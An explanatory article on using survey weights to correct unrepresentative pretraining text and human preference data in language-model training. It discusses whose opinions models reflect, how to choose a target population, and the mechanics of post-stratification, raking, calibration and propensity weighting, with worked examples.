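# Applying survey weighting to unrepresentative pretraining text and human preference data

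## Why training data are unrepresentative and what a survey weight does

A survey weight is a number that a statistician multiplies one respondent's answers by before adding up the results. Pollsters use weights because the people who answer a survey seldom match the population they come from. In many countries, for example, more women than men respond, so pollsters count each man's answers slightly more and each woman's slightly less. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also depend on what particular people happened to write or judge, and there is a small body of research on whether the same correction would work for them.

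### Where people's words enter a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. It learns to continue a text much as the people who wrote its training data might have done. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which other models generated. Anthropic's web page collector, or crawler, skips pages that require a password or a sign-in, so it gathers only text that somebody was able and willing to publish openly. People who are offline, or who read every day but never post, add nothing to this text, while one prolific blogger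 may add thousands of pages.

Preference data are the best-known ingredient of post-training, which turns the text-imitating model into an assistant. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers commonly reduce these grades to a plain choice between the two responses before training. The chosen response may still be incorrect, because the rater only judged it better than the alternative.

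In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the choices to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then train the language model to generate responses that get high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. Both methods usually count every comparison equally, regardless of who made it, so a group that supplies most of the comparisons has most of the influence.

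### How much still depends on human raters

Weighting raters can only change the part of training that comes from raters, and that part has shrunk. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, starting with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which learned from human demonstrations and comparisons. By 2024, published recipes had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. In 2025 this became the main training method behind some leading models, and in 2026 several developers trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged their skills into one model.

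Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics, which are written lists of what a good response should contain. A model can apply either one in place of a human. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater, and Constitutional AI, a version in which written principles guide the model's judgments. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs from one dollar to ten or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. He calls AI feedback the default.

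Developers still use human comparisons, though. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some studies in Lambert's review found the best results when humans judged the hard cases and a model judged the rest. Anthropic still pays crowd workers for "preference selection", while describing the aim of its post-training as behavior that fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document the company wrote. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists reports that users send through thumbs and feedback buttons among the data the company collects, and the people who press those buttons are a self-selected sample.

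People outside the companies don't know the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models (Lambert), so it is uncertain how much weighting the raters would affect those models. Rater weights would act directly on human comparisons and indirectly on any AI judge trained on them, but would not change the wording of a constitution.

### Who the raters are

The public figures on raters are old. Of the workers who labeled data for InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi, and almost none were 65 or over. In a 2012 comparison, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. Developers have disclosed too little since then for outsiders to judge whose preferences a deployed model reflects, according to *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026),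 a critical reading of OpenAI's documents from 2017 onward. The paper treats RLHF as a form of survey research and finds that it falls short of survey standards, including in how it defines the population.

Selection bias arises when whatever leads people to take part also affects their answers. An unrepresentative pool does no harm if everyone would give the same answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, illustrate selection bias with a health insurance survey that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms. People with insurance are more likely to be there, so the survey overstates coverage. In their labeling example, a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in the bike lane is more likely than other people both to sign up to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations and to see a violation in a doubtful picture.

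There is evidence that raters' characteristics affect their labels. In studies that Eckman and colleagues cite, raters' age and education influenced whether they judged a Wikipedia comment to be a personal attack, and conservative raters flagged anti-Black language less often. In the Wikipedia study and one other, researchers trained separate models on labels from different groups, such as women and men, and the models made different predictions. Raters' characteristics probably affect RLHF more than most labeling, because which response is better is largely a matter of opinion.

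### Whose opinions models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) published an early measurement of the result, and still the most cited, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They used Pew's survey weights to calculate how the US public and 60 demographic groups within it answered each question. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

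Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on the neighboring answer scores 0.67 against that group, and one that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0. By this measure, each of the 60 groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the models did. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

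The models also matched some groups better than others, and the favored groups differed between models with only pretraining and those also trained on human feedback. OpenAI's davinci, which had only pretraining, matched people with incomes below $30,000 more closely (0.801) than people with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.777). Its text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback, matched the richer group more closely (0.708) than the poorer one (0.692). Overall, OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned toward the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans.

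The raters may be partly responsible, since the results fit what OpenAI had published about InstructGPT's workforce. Santurkar and colleagues were careful about this explanation because the raters and data behind OpenAI's production models were not public. Two of their other results also suggest limits to what weighting the raters could have achieved. First, all nine models, including those trained without human feedback, represented people aged 65 and over, the widowed and those who often attend religious services poorly, so the pretraining text is probably part of the cause. Second, the reversal between income groups is small compared with the drop in both scores. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people within real groups disagree. Different rater weights might have changed which answer the model favoured, but would not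 by themselves have restored that disagreement.

Later work has mostly found the problem to be harder than a lean toward one group. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which reviews the studies since 2023, concludes that steering a model, for instance by asking it to answer as a member of a particular group, narrows the gaps without closing them. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared such prompts with extra training on Reddit posts from the group's own members, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The extra training brought answers to single questions closer to the human ones. Neither technique reproduced the correlations between opinions, such as the tendency of people who support one policy to oppose another.

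Boelaert and colleagues (2025) described a "machine bias" in which models' answers varied too little between demographic groups, and the groups they misrepresented changed with the model and topic. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis and extended it to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It covered up to 687 groups and 164 combinations of model variant, question and way of obtaining the answer. The median score for closeness to each group's answers was 0.83 out of 1, but the median score for putting the differences between the right groups was 0.06. A model can therefore look representative on average while showing almost nothing about which groups disagree.

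Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how the mix of opinions in training data affects a model, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used OpinionQA to build training sets in which one group's typical answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of ten percentage points. On questions the training covered, the models favored the larger group's answers even more than the data did, although this effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering.

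### What a weight does

Suppose a population has two equal groups, A and B, and a pool of 300 raters has 100 from A and 200 from B. Group A is half of the population but a third of the pool, so each of its raters gets a weight of (1/2) ÷ (1/3) = 1.5. Group B is two thirds of the pool, so each of its raters gets a weight of (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 0.75. With these weights, each group counts as 150 raters.

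Suppose that 60% of the raters in A prefer the more cautious of two responses, compared with 30% in B. Without weights, 120 of the 300 raters prefer it, or 40%. Weighting the same answers gives 45%, halfway between the two groups' figures, because the groups are equally large in the population.

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who did not. The 100 raters from A represent everybody in A, including people who would never label data for a living. If those raters are unusual, the weight magnifies their effect on the estimate. For example, if only 40% of group A as a whole prefers the cautious response, and the raters from B are typical of their group, the true figure for the population is 35%. The unweighted estimate is then 5 points off and the weighted estimate is 10 points off, but nobody could detect the larger error from the rater data.

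Weighting also cannot represent a group that has no raters. If a dataset has only one or two raters over 65, a developer could give their judgments more weight, but those one or two people would then speak for their whole generation.

### The proposal to borrow from surveys

In a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Eckman and colleagues argue that collecting labels is enough like running a web survey for AI developers to use what survey researchers already know. They see three ways to reduce selection bias. Developers could recruit a broader pool of raters, although many people have no interest in labeling data. They could train raters to judge more uniformly, which is expensive, and counterproductive when the aim is to capture a range of opinion. Or they could accept that raters differ and use weights to correct the balance among them.

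The paper leaves experiments on weighting to future work. It also states that weights help only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that affect both whether people take part and how they judge, which is another form of the assumption about A and B. Developers can easily ask about age and sex, but their forms don't ask whether badly parked cars irritate people. Some crowd workers also give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy, and weights based on those answers count the wrong people more.

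Much of the proposal concerns errors that weighting cannot correct. In one experiment the paper describes, labelers reported more hate speech and offensive language when asked about each on a separate screen than when asked about both on the same screen. If screen layout shifts every group's answers in the same direction, reweighting the groups does not remove the error.

### Weighting people and weighting text

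In preference data, an identifiable person makes each judgment, so the developer can ask raters about their age, education or country and compare the answers with a census. Raters often decide when to stop, so one may supply ten comparisons and another a thousand. The developer therefore has to adjust each person's weight for the number of comparisons they supplied before applying it to those comparisons.

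The unit in pretraining text is a document, whose author is usually unknown and has to be guessed, if it has a single author at all. The amount of text is also a poor guide to how many people wrote it. If one person writes 900 posts and 100 people write one each, less than 1% of the writers produced 90% of the posts. Weighting a document also has wider effects than weighting a rater's comparison. Counting a comparison twice gives the rater's taste more influence over how the assistant responds, whereas counting a web page twice also increases the influence of its facts, errors, dialect and subject matter.

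Both kinds of weight need a target population, because the numerator of each is a share of that population. Eckman and colleagues deliberately leave open whether that population should be the people who use a model or everyone it affects.

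## Choosing the population the data should represent

Before calculating any weights, a developer has to decide which population the data should represent, and can't derive the answer from statistics. The main candidates are the adults of a country, humanity as a whole, the users of a product, and the people its outputs affect. When these populations have different tastes, changing the target population can change which response the weighted ratings favor, even if the ratings stay the same.

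### The candidate populations

Researchers who weight judgments about language models have tended to choose the adults of one or two countries as their target population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), for example, targets US adults, although its raters came from several countries. Choosing a country makes sense because governments publish good figures about their residents, and citizens already make binding decisions together through elections. But chatbots usually have users in more than one country, and weights for US adults don't represent users in Lagos or São Paulo.

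The world's population is a better match for the reach of a general-purpose assistant, but a poor guide to local matters. More than a third of the world's people live in India and China, so counting everyone equally would give those two countries more than a third of the influence over how the assistant explains French table manners. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the more basic objection that people disagree too much for "the values of humanity" to be a single target at any useful level of detail. A developer can still calculate a worldwide average, but it may not match the views of any community.

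A company has a commercial reason to target its own users. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends sampling from a product's end users, and notes that this works best when the researcher already knows who they are. But users are a self-selected group, and the mix can change quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among active users whose first names suggested a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, compared with 48% by June 2025. If OpenAI had weighted its raters to match the first users, men would have had about 80% of the influence over a product that women later used at least as much.

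The people a system affects arguably have the strongest moral claim to be represented, and they may not be its users. Officials might use a tool that scores applications for a public permit, for example, but its mistakes harm the applicants. *Relative Principals* predicts the most serious failures in cases like this, where the people affected are different from those who build, sell or use the system. The developer of a narrow tool can say who the affected people are, but for a general assistant they include everyone who reads an email it drafted or attends a class it helped plan, and no list of them exists.

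### Counting persons, usage or stakes

Besides choosing a population, researchers must decide how much each member should count. Opinion polls conventionally count each member of the population equally, which suits questions about what a public thinks. A company might instead weight people by how much they use the model, because somebody who sends fifty messages a day encounters its faults more often than somebody who sends one a month.

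The two methods can give quite different populations. For part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 ChatGPT users. In one, users appeared in proportion to the number of messages they sent, while in the other, no user contributed more than six messages. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all adult messages in the study, so weighting by usage would give them nearly half the influence, whatever their share of users.

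Making permit applicants the target population and counting each of them once is easier to defend than weighting people by how much they have to lose. An applicant who is wrongly turned down loses far more than an official who has to check a score by hand, but there is no agreed unit for such losses, and a developer who assigned the numbers could produce almost any result.

### How the target can change the winner

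Suppose that 80% of a rater pool is under 40, and that 70% of these younger raters prefer response A to response B, compared with 40% of older raters. Without weights, the share preferring A is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. The developer considers three target populations with different age structures and calculates weights for each.

| Target | Share under 40 | Weight for raters under 40 | Weight for older raters | Preference for A |
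|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted pool) | 80% | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| A country's adults | 45% | 0.56 | 2.75 | 53.5% |
| The product's users | 70% | 0.88 | 1.5 | 61% |
| People the outputs affect | 30% | 0.38 | 3.5 | 49% |

A wins under the first two targets and loses narrowly under the third. A's share is 40% plus 0.3 percentage points for each percent of the target that is under 40, so B wins whenever less than a third of the target is under 40. Weighting users by the number of messages they send also changes A's share. If users under 40 each send twice as many messages as older users, they send about 82% of the messages, and A's share rises to almost 65%, slightly higher than in the unweighted pool.

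The choice of target population doesn't affect the result when groups agree, and it matters less when they disagree only mildly. If 70% of younger raters and 55% of older raters preferred A, the choice would change the size of A's lead but could not reverse it.

Real raters' preferences differ by age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), of the research recruitment company Prolific, compared 28 models. They had 23,404 people in the US and UK chat with two unnamed models at once and choose between them, then weighted the results to the two countries' censuses. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in the UK,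 it came second and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older people, so a company could reasonably have picked either model, depending on whom it meant to serve.

### Where the margins come from

Weighting requires a margin for each characteristic, which is the distribution of that characteristic in the target population. For a country's adults, most margins come from the census or large official surveys. Sana and colleagues took ethnicity, age, gender, education, employment and marital status from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The bureau does not ask about religion, so Sana and colleagues took that margin from a national survey by the Pew Research Center. They matched each characteristic separately, so their panel had roughly the right share of women and of graduates, but not necessarily the right share of women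 with degrees.

A margin from a survey has its own sampling error and can go out of date. Its categories also have to match the ones on the raters' form. Raters often answer "Prefer not to say", which has no counterpart in the population because everybody has an age and an employment status. Sana and colleagues set no quota for that answer.

If the target population is all of humanity, a developer would have to combine sources. The United Nations publishes population estimates by country, age and sex, while the World Values Survey measures things that censuses don't, such as how important religion is to people. The survey's national samples are broadly similar in size regardless of the country's population, so a pooled figure gives each Dutch adult many times the weight of each Indian adult unless the analyst weights countries by population. The survey also leaves out some countries.

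Most products have no equivalent of a census. Chatterji and colleagues worked with OpenAI's own records but still had to rely on self-reported ages and use first names as a guide to gender. They could match only a subset of users to public information about jobs and education, and for privacy reasons they saw only group totals. They also excluded users who had opted out of training on their chats, and most of their data omitted people who used ChatGPT without an account. An outside researcher would know even less, and a developer that releases a model for anyone to download may not know who runs it. Margins for the people a system affects exist only in special cases, such as when a permit office keeps records of its applicants. Web text usually has no agreed target population.

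A weighted survey can also be used to judge a model. For an early example, the Korean benchmark *KorNAT*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,000 questions about social issues in South Korea and put them to 6,174 Korean adults, collecting an average of 219 answers per question. People aged 60 and over were 11.47% of the respondents but 19.96% of the population, so weighting by age alone would give each of them a weight of about 1.7. Lee and colleagues weighted the answers by age, gender, education, area of residence and income, then scored each model by the weighted share of respondents who had chosen the same answer as the model.

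Weighting changed the seven models' scores on this main measure by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest possible score, which a model would get by always picking the most popular answer, rose from 0.421 to 0.450. Weighting therefore did change the estimate of Korean opinion, but not in a way that separated these models. All seven, including GPT-4 and PaLM-2, are now obsolete, but the method can still be used to check a model against a chosen public.

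### What to record about raters

A developer can only weight by characteristics that appear both in the margins and in the records about raters, and asking thousands of crowd workers for missing details later is difficult. Most published datasets lack the rater information needed for weighting. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 labeling tasks in 1,603 research papers. The papers stated how raters were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but mentioned raters' language proficiency for only 24% and often omitted age, gender and other personal characteristics. The team also checked 72 further tasks by hand and found no description that included raters' political orientation.

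For subjective tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting relevant rater characteristics, such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. Weighting also requires an anonymous identifier that links each judgment to a rater. The researchers warn against collecting sensitive information that a study doesn't need or that could put raters at risk. This warning conflicts with the need to report rater characteristics, because those that divide opinion most sharply are often the ones people have most reason to keep private.

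The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organizations process "special categories" of personal data only on specific legal grounds, such as a person's explicit consent. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender, education and country of residence are personal data too, but they are not special categories. A developer in the EU who wanted to copy the US targets of Sana and colleagues would therefore face stricter rules for ethnicity and religion than for the other five characteristics.

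In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened another legal route, on the reasoning that correcting bias is a substantial public interest. It added *Article 4a* to the EU AI Act, which permits developers of AI models to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Previously only providers of systems that the act classes as high-risk had this permission. The bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate. Developers must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

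These conditions probably cover some rater weighting but not all of it. They could plausibly cover a shortage of Muslim raters for a hate speech filter, but not for comparing poems. The ban on sharing could cause difficulties for developers that buy judgments from a contractor. After deleting the data, a developer could not recalculate the weights for a different target population. The law may change again. EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a position that would loosen data protection and make more personal data available for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI Training, Less Data Protection").

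### What raters are for

Weighting raters by population share makes sense only if they are meant to represent a population, and people who collect preference data disagree about whether they are. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026), a philosopher, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' own judgments to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public.

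InstructGPT's raters had the first role. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring they favored raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Such a project doesn't need demographic weights, and they would work badly anyway because the hiring test would already have removed many of the people in each group who disagreed with the researchers.

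If raters supply evidence about facts, expertise matters more than representativeness. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when adding raters helps with questions like this. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, and larger groups do better still. But if each is right only 40% of the time, which is quite possible on a specialist question, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Paying a few pharmacists to judge the answers would reduce these errors, while weighting the original group to match the census would not.

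Some facts require a varied group instead. Harm is an example, because people in different situations notice different dangers. A wheelchair user may spot a problem in travel advice that a hundred other raters miss. Coyne points out that this is an argument for diversity among raters, not for proportional representation. One attentive wheelchair user can be enough to find the problem, whatever share of the population uses wheelchairs.

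Raters can also provide evidence of what a community believes, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. Survey weights are well suited to this use because the fact being measured is a distribution of opinion. Coyne concludes that in this case developers should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority verdict, and should not remove raters for disagreeing with each other. Under the authority model, the raters should also mirror the public, but the reason is that people deserve a say. Coyne recommends this model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should answer a disputed question about an election.

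Coyne advises collecting separate judgments for separate qualities and treating each in the way that suits it. A developer could then weight judgments of offensiveness to match the population and leave judgments of accuracy to specialists. Ordinary preference data make this difficult because raters combine accuracy, tone and politeness in a single choice of the better response. Petrova and colleagues asked about qualities separately, and the answers differed. Grok 3, a model from xAI, ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style. Raters declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing the overall winner but in 65% on trust, ethics and safety, so most comparisons on that quality provided no preference to weight.

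### Minorities, rights and consent

Proportional weights can leave a minority permanently outvoted. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 90% of its members find a response degrading, compared with 20% of everyone else. Correctly weighted data would show 23.5% of the public objecting, so the response would easily pass a majority vote. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that combining such judgments in a single reward model can erase minority views.

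An unweighted pool is no safer, since the group might make up only 1% of it. The common defense of majority rule, that people who lose one vote win others, holds for groups whose membership shifts from question to question, but a small religious or ethnic group may lose every vote on the subjects it cares about most. Coyne therefore allows for weighting some groups above their population share. In the example, however, the group would need about 43% of the total weight before a majority objected, and the result would then no longer describe the population. The developer would do better to look at the group's answers separately and set a rule, for example that a response fails if most members of any group it describes find it degrading. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* suggests that companies could also give different users different responses. This removes the need to choose a single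 response on matters of taste, but not where the response concerns somebody else.

Others object to letting preferences decide how a model should behave. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that what people want often harms their own societies, even when a developer aggregates their preferences fairly. It proposes fixed requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, while allowing for different conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what a model should do but not as the final standard, and lists expert judgment, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable among the alternatives to average opinion. Survey weights can improve an estimate of average opinion but are of little use for applying the other standards. Weighting can still be useful under fixed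 requirements, because many comparisons are between two responses that both meet them. Developers would also still need to choose a population, since laws differ between countries.

The remaining objection is that raters who match the public in age and education do not represent it in the political sense, because nobody elected them or agreed to be bound by them. Drawing on philosophers who defend choosing legislators by lottery, Coyne replies that a randomly chosen, representative group might have some authority even though a single rater has none, provided that the company agrees to follow the group's judgments. This reply is weaker for weighted data than for a real lottery. Most rater pools are self-selected, so the great majority of the public never had a chance to take part, and weighting the data afterward does not change that.

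A poll doesn't require such authority. Nobody consents to be represented by the thousand people in an election poll, but the poll is still useful because it only estimates opinion and doesn't make a decision. A company can likewise defend weighted preference data as an estimate of what a population, such as US adults, would prefer. Coyne warns that companies may claim more than this by presenting a model's behavior as the public's choice while they still write the instructions and overrule the answers they dislike.

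## Calculating the weights and their cost in precision

Developers can calculate weights from population figures in several ways. The best method depends mainly on how detailed the figures are and how many raters are in each group.

Suppose 1,000 raters compare responses A and B. The pool has four cells: 500 young raters with a degree (70% prefer A), 200 young raters without one (60%), 200 older raters with a degree (50%) and 100 older raters without one (40%). Across the whole pool, 61% prefer A. In the target population, only 40% of people are young and 35% have a degree.

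### Post-stratification

The simplest method divides population share by pool share, as in the earlier example of groups A and B, but does so for every cell. A rater in cell c gets the weight

w = (N_c ÷ N) ÷ (n_c ÷ n)

where N_c is the number of people in that cell of the population, N is the size of the whole population, and n_c and n are the same counts for the rater pool. The blog post *Survey Statistics* explains the name: in stratified sampling the researcher divides the population into groups before drawing the sample, and in post-stratification the researcher does so afterward.

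The two margins are not enough for this formula, because it needs the population share of each cell. Suppose a census table shows that 25% of people are young with a degree, 15% are young without one, 10% are older with one and 50% are older without one. The weights are then 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 for the first cell, 0.75 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 5 for the fourth. The weighted estimate is

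0.25 × 70% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.50 × 40% = 51.5%

so A's clear lead in the pool becomes a near tie in the population.

When the cell totals are available and no cell in the sample is empty or very small, Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, prefer this method to matching only the margins, because it uses all the information in the table. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) had data that met both conditions. They weighted a million computer-generated profiles of fictitious Koreans to official statistics on sex, age and province. The smallest of their 204 cells contained 246 profiles, and the weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24.

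Rater pools are far smaller, and the number of cells grows quickly with each added characteristic. Crossing six age groups with two genders, five levels of education, five ethnic groups, three employment statuses and four marital statuses gives 3,600 cells. A pool of 1,000 raters would leave most of them empty, and a census office may not publish a table that crosses all six characteristics.

### Raking

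Raking needs only the margins, so those six characteristics require 25 numbers instead of 3,600. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the procedure in 1940. In *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, Fienberg (1970) credits them with first proposing it and gives a simple proof that it converges, meaning the repeated adjustments settle on an answer.

The developer gives every rater a starting weight of 1, then corrects one characteristic at a time. The example has 700 young raters but should have 400, so the developer multiplies their weights by 400 ÷ 700 = 0.571. The 300 older raters should count as 600, so their weights double. Age is now correct, but raters with degrees count as 686 people instead of 350. The developer multiplies their weights by 350 ÷ 686 = 0.510 and the weights of raters without degrees by 650 ÷ 314 = 2.068. This corrects education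 but makes age slightly wrong again, because young raters now count as 382 people instead of 400. The developer keeps adjusting age and education in turn until both are right.

| | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 500 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| After correcting age | 286 | 114 | 400 | 200 |
| After correcting education | 146 | 236 | 204 | 414 |
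| After correcting age again | 153 | 247 | 198 | 402 |
| Final weighted count | 152 | 248 | 198 | 402 |
| Final weight per rater | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 4.02 |

With these weights, A's share is again 51.5%.

According to *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009), raking usually takes three to ten rounds. It can take many more if there are a lot of characteristics, if a category contains less than 1% of the sample, or if the sample is far from its targets. Battaglia and colleagues suggest setting a maximum of, for example, 75 rounds in case the process never converges. They also recommend correcting the most important characteristic last, because the final step makes that characteristic match its target exactly.

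They also offer a way to handle people who decline to answer a question. If 5% of the raters in the example had withheld their age, the developer could create a "missing" category with a target of 5% and shrink the other two targets in proportion, from 40% to 38% and from 60% to 57%. This keeps those raters in the data without guessing their ages, but it assumes that young and older people are equally likely to withhold their age.

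Battaglia and colleagues accept raking on characteristics that affect both participation and answers. They also accept characteristics such as gender, which may matter little to the results, because readers would distrust a sample that was unbalanced on them.

### Why matching margins is not enough

Correct margins don't guarantee correct combinations, as with the panel that Sana and colleagues matched to US adults. Young people with degrees make up 15% of the raked pool but 25% of the population in the census table. Raking can't correct this because it only multiplies whole rows or columns of the table, which preserves the relationship between age and education in the original pool. In that pool, the odds of having a degree are 2.5 to 1 for young raters and 2 to 1 for older ones, a ratio of 1.25. Raking leaves this ratio unchanged, but in the census table it is more than 8, because far fewer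 older people have degrees.

This discrepancy doesn't affect the estimate in the example. Being young adds 20 percentage points to the preference for A with or without a degree, and having a degree adds 10 at any age. The population's preference for A therefore depends only on the margins, and is 40% + 0.4 × 20 + 0.35 × 10 = 51.5%. If 90% of young raters with degrees preferred A, instead of 70%, post-stratification would give the correct figure of 56.5%, but raking would give 54.5%.

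Song and Hong measured the same kind of discrepancy in the Korean profiles by adding up the absolute differences between the weighted and official cell shares and halving the total. The result is the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup made from those cells. Raking reduced it from 1.8 percentage points to 0.7. In the example, it would still be almost 20 points after raking because the relationship between age and education is so different among the raters than in the population. The Korean profiles were much closer to the population before raking because their developer had used official population data to generate them.

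A developer who has a census table that crosses two of the characteristics can use it as a single margin. For example, they could rake to age by education, then to gender, then to region. Battaglia and colleagues recommend combining characteristics this way when the two are strongly related and the sample has enough people in each combination.

### Calibration

Many different sets of weights match the same margins, so a developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Deville and Särndal's rule is to change the starting weights as little as possible. Their method, calibration, chooses the weights w that minimize

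Σ G(w_i, d_i), subject to Σ w_i x_i = X

Here d_i is rater i's starting weight, which is 1 for everyone in a self-selected pool, and G measures how far the new weight is from d_i. Under the second part, the weighted total of each characteristic x must equal its known population total X, scaled to the size of the pool. The characteristic can be a category, such as having a degree, or a quantity, such as income.

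Raking and post-stratification are special cases of calibration. Calibration gives the post-stratification weights if the totals X are the sizes of all the cells. If X contains only the margins, the weights depend on G. Raking uses G = w log(w/d) − w + d, which never produces a negative weight but can produce very large ones. The simplest alternative is G = (w − d)² ÷ d, which is equivalent to estimating the effects of age and education by linear regression and applying them to the population. This choice gives the four cells weights of 0.11, 1.72, 1.47 and 3.07.

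Using the squared difference reduces the largest weight but can also produce negative weights. If only 25% of the population had degrees, the weight for young raters with degrees would be −0.02, and each additional vote for A from that group would slightly lower A's share.

Deville and Särndal prove that all reasonable choices of G give nearly the same estimate in large random samples, whose totals approach those of the population as the sample grows. A self-selected pool can stay just as skewed however many people join, so the choice of G can still matter for rater data. When 90% of young raters with degrees prefer A, the squared difference gives 52.6% and raking gives 54.5%, while the true figure is 56.5%.

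Calibration is most useful when the population figures vary in quality. INSEE, the French national statistics office, had accurate figures on age and sex for a survey of 18- to 24-year-olds, but its administrative figures on students and benefit recipients used slightly different definitions. Sautory's *Calibration Techniques* describes how INSEE weighted the survey to match the age and sex figures exactly and the administrative figures approximately. A developer could do the same with census figures on age and rougher estimates of how often people use chatbots.

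### Propensity weighting

In a random survey, researchers know each person's chance of selection and weight that person by 1 divided by that chance. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of an American study of children born in large cities, which oversampled births to unmarried mothers at a ratio of 3 to 1. The researchers chose this ratio, so they could correct for it. Nobody knows a rater's chance of joining a self-selected pool, so propensity weighting estimates it.

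The method needs a reference sample, usually a high-quality survey that asked some of the same questions as the raters' form. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, describe the steps. The analyst combines the two datasets and marks the people who came from the self-selected one. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, then estimates each person's probability p of being in that dataset from the characteristics x:

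log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The regression must also account for how many people in the population each member of the reference sample represents. Each rater's weight is then 1 ÷ p.

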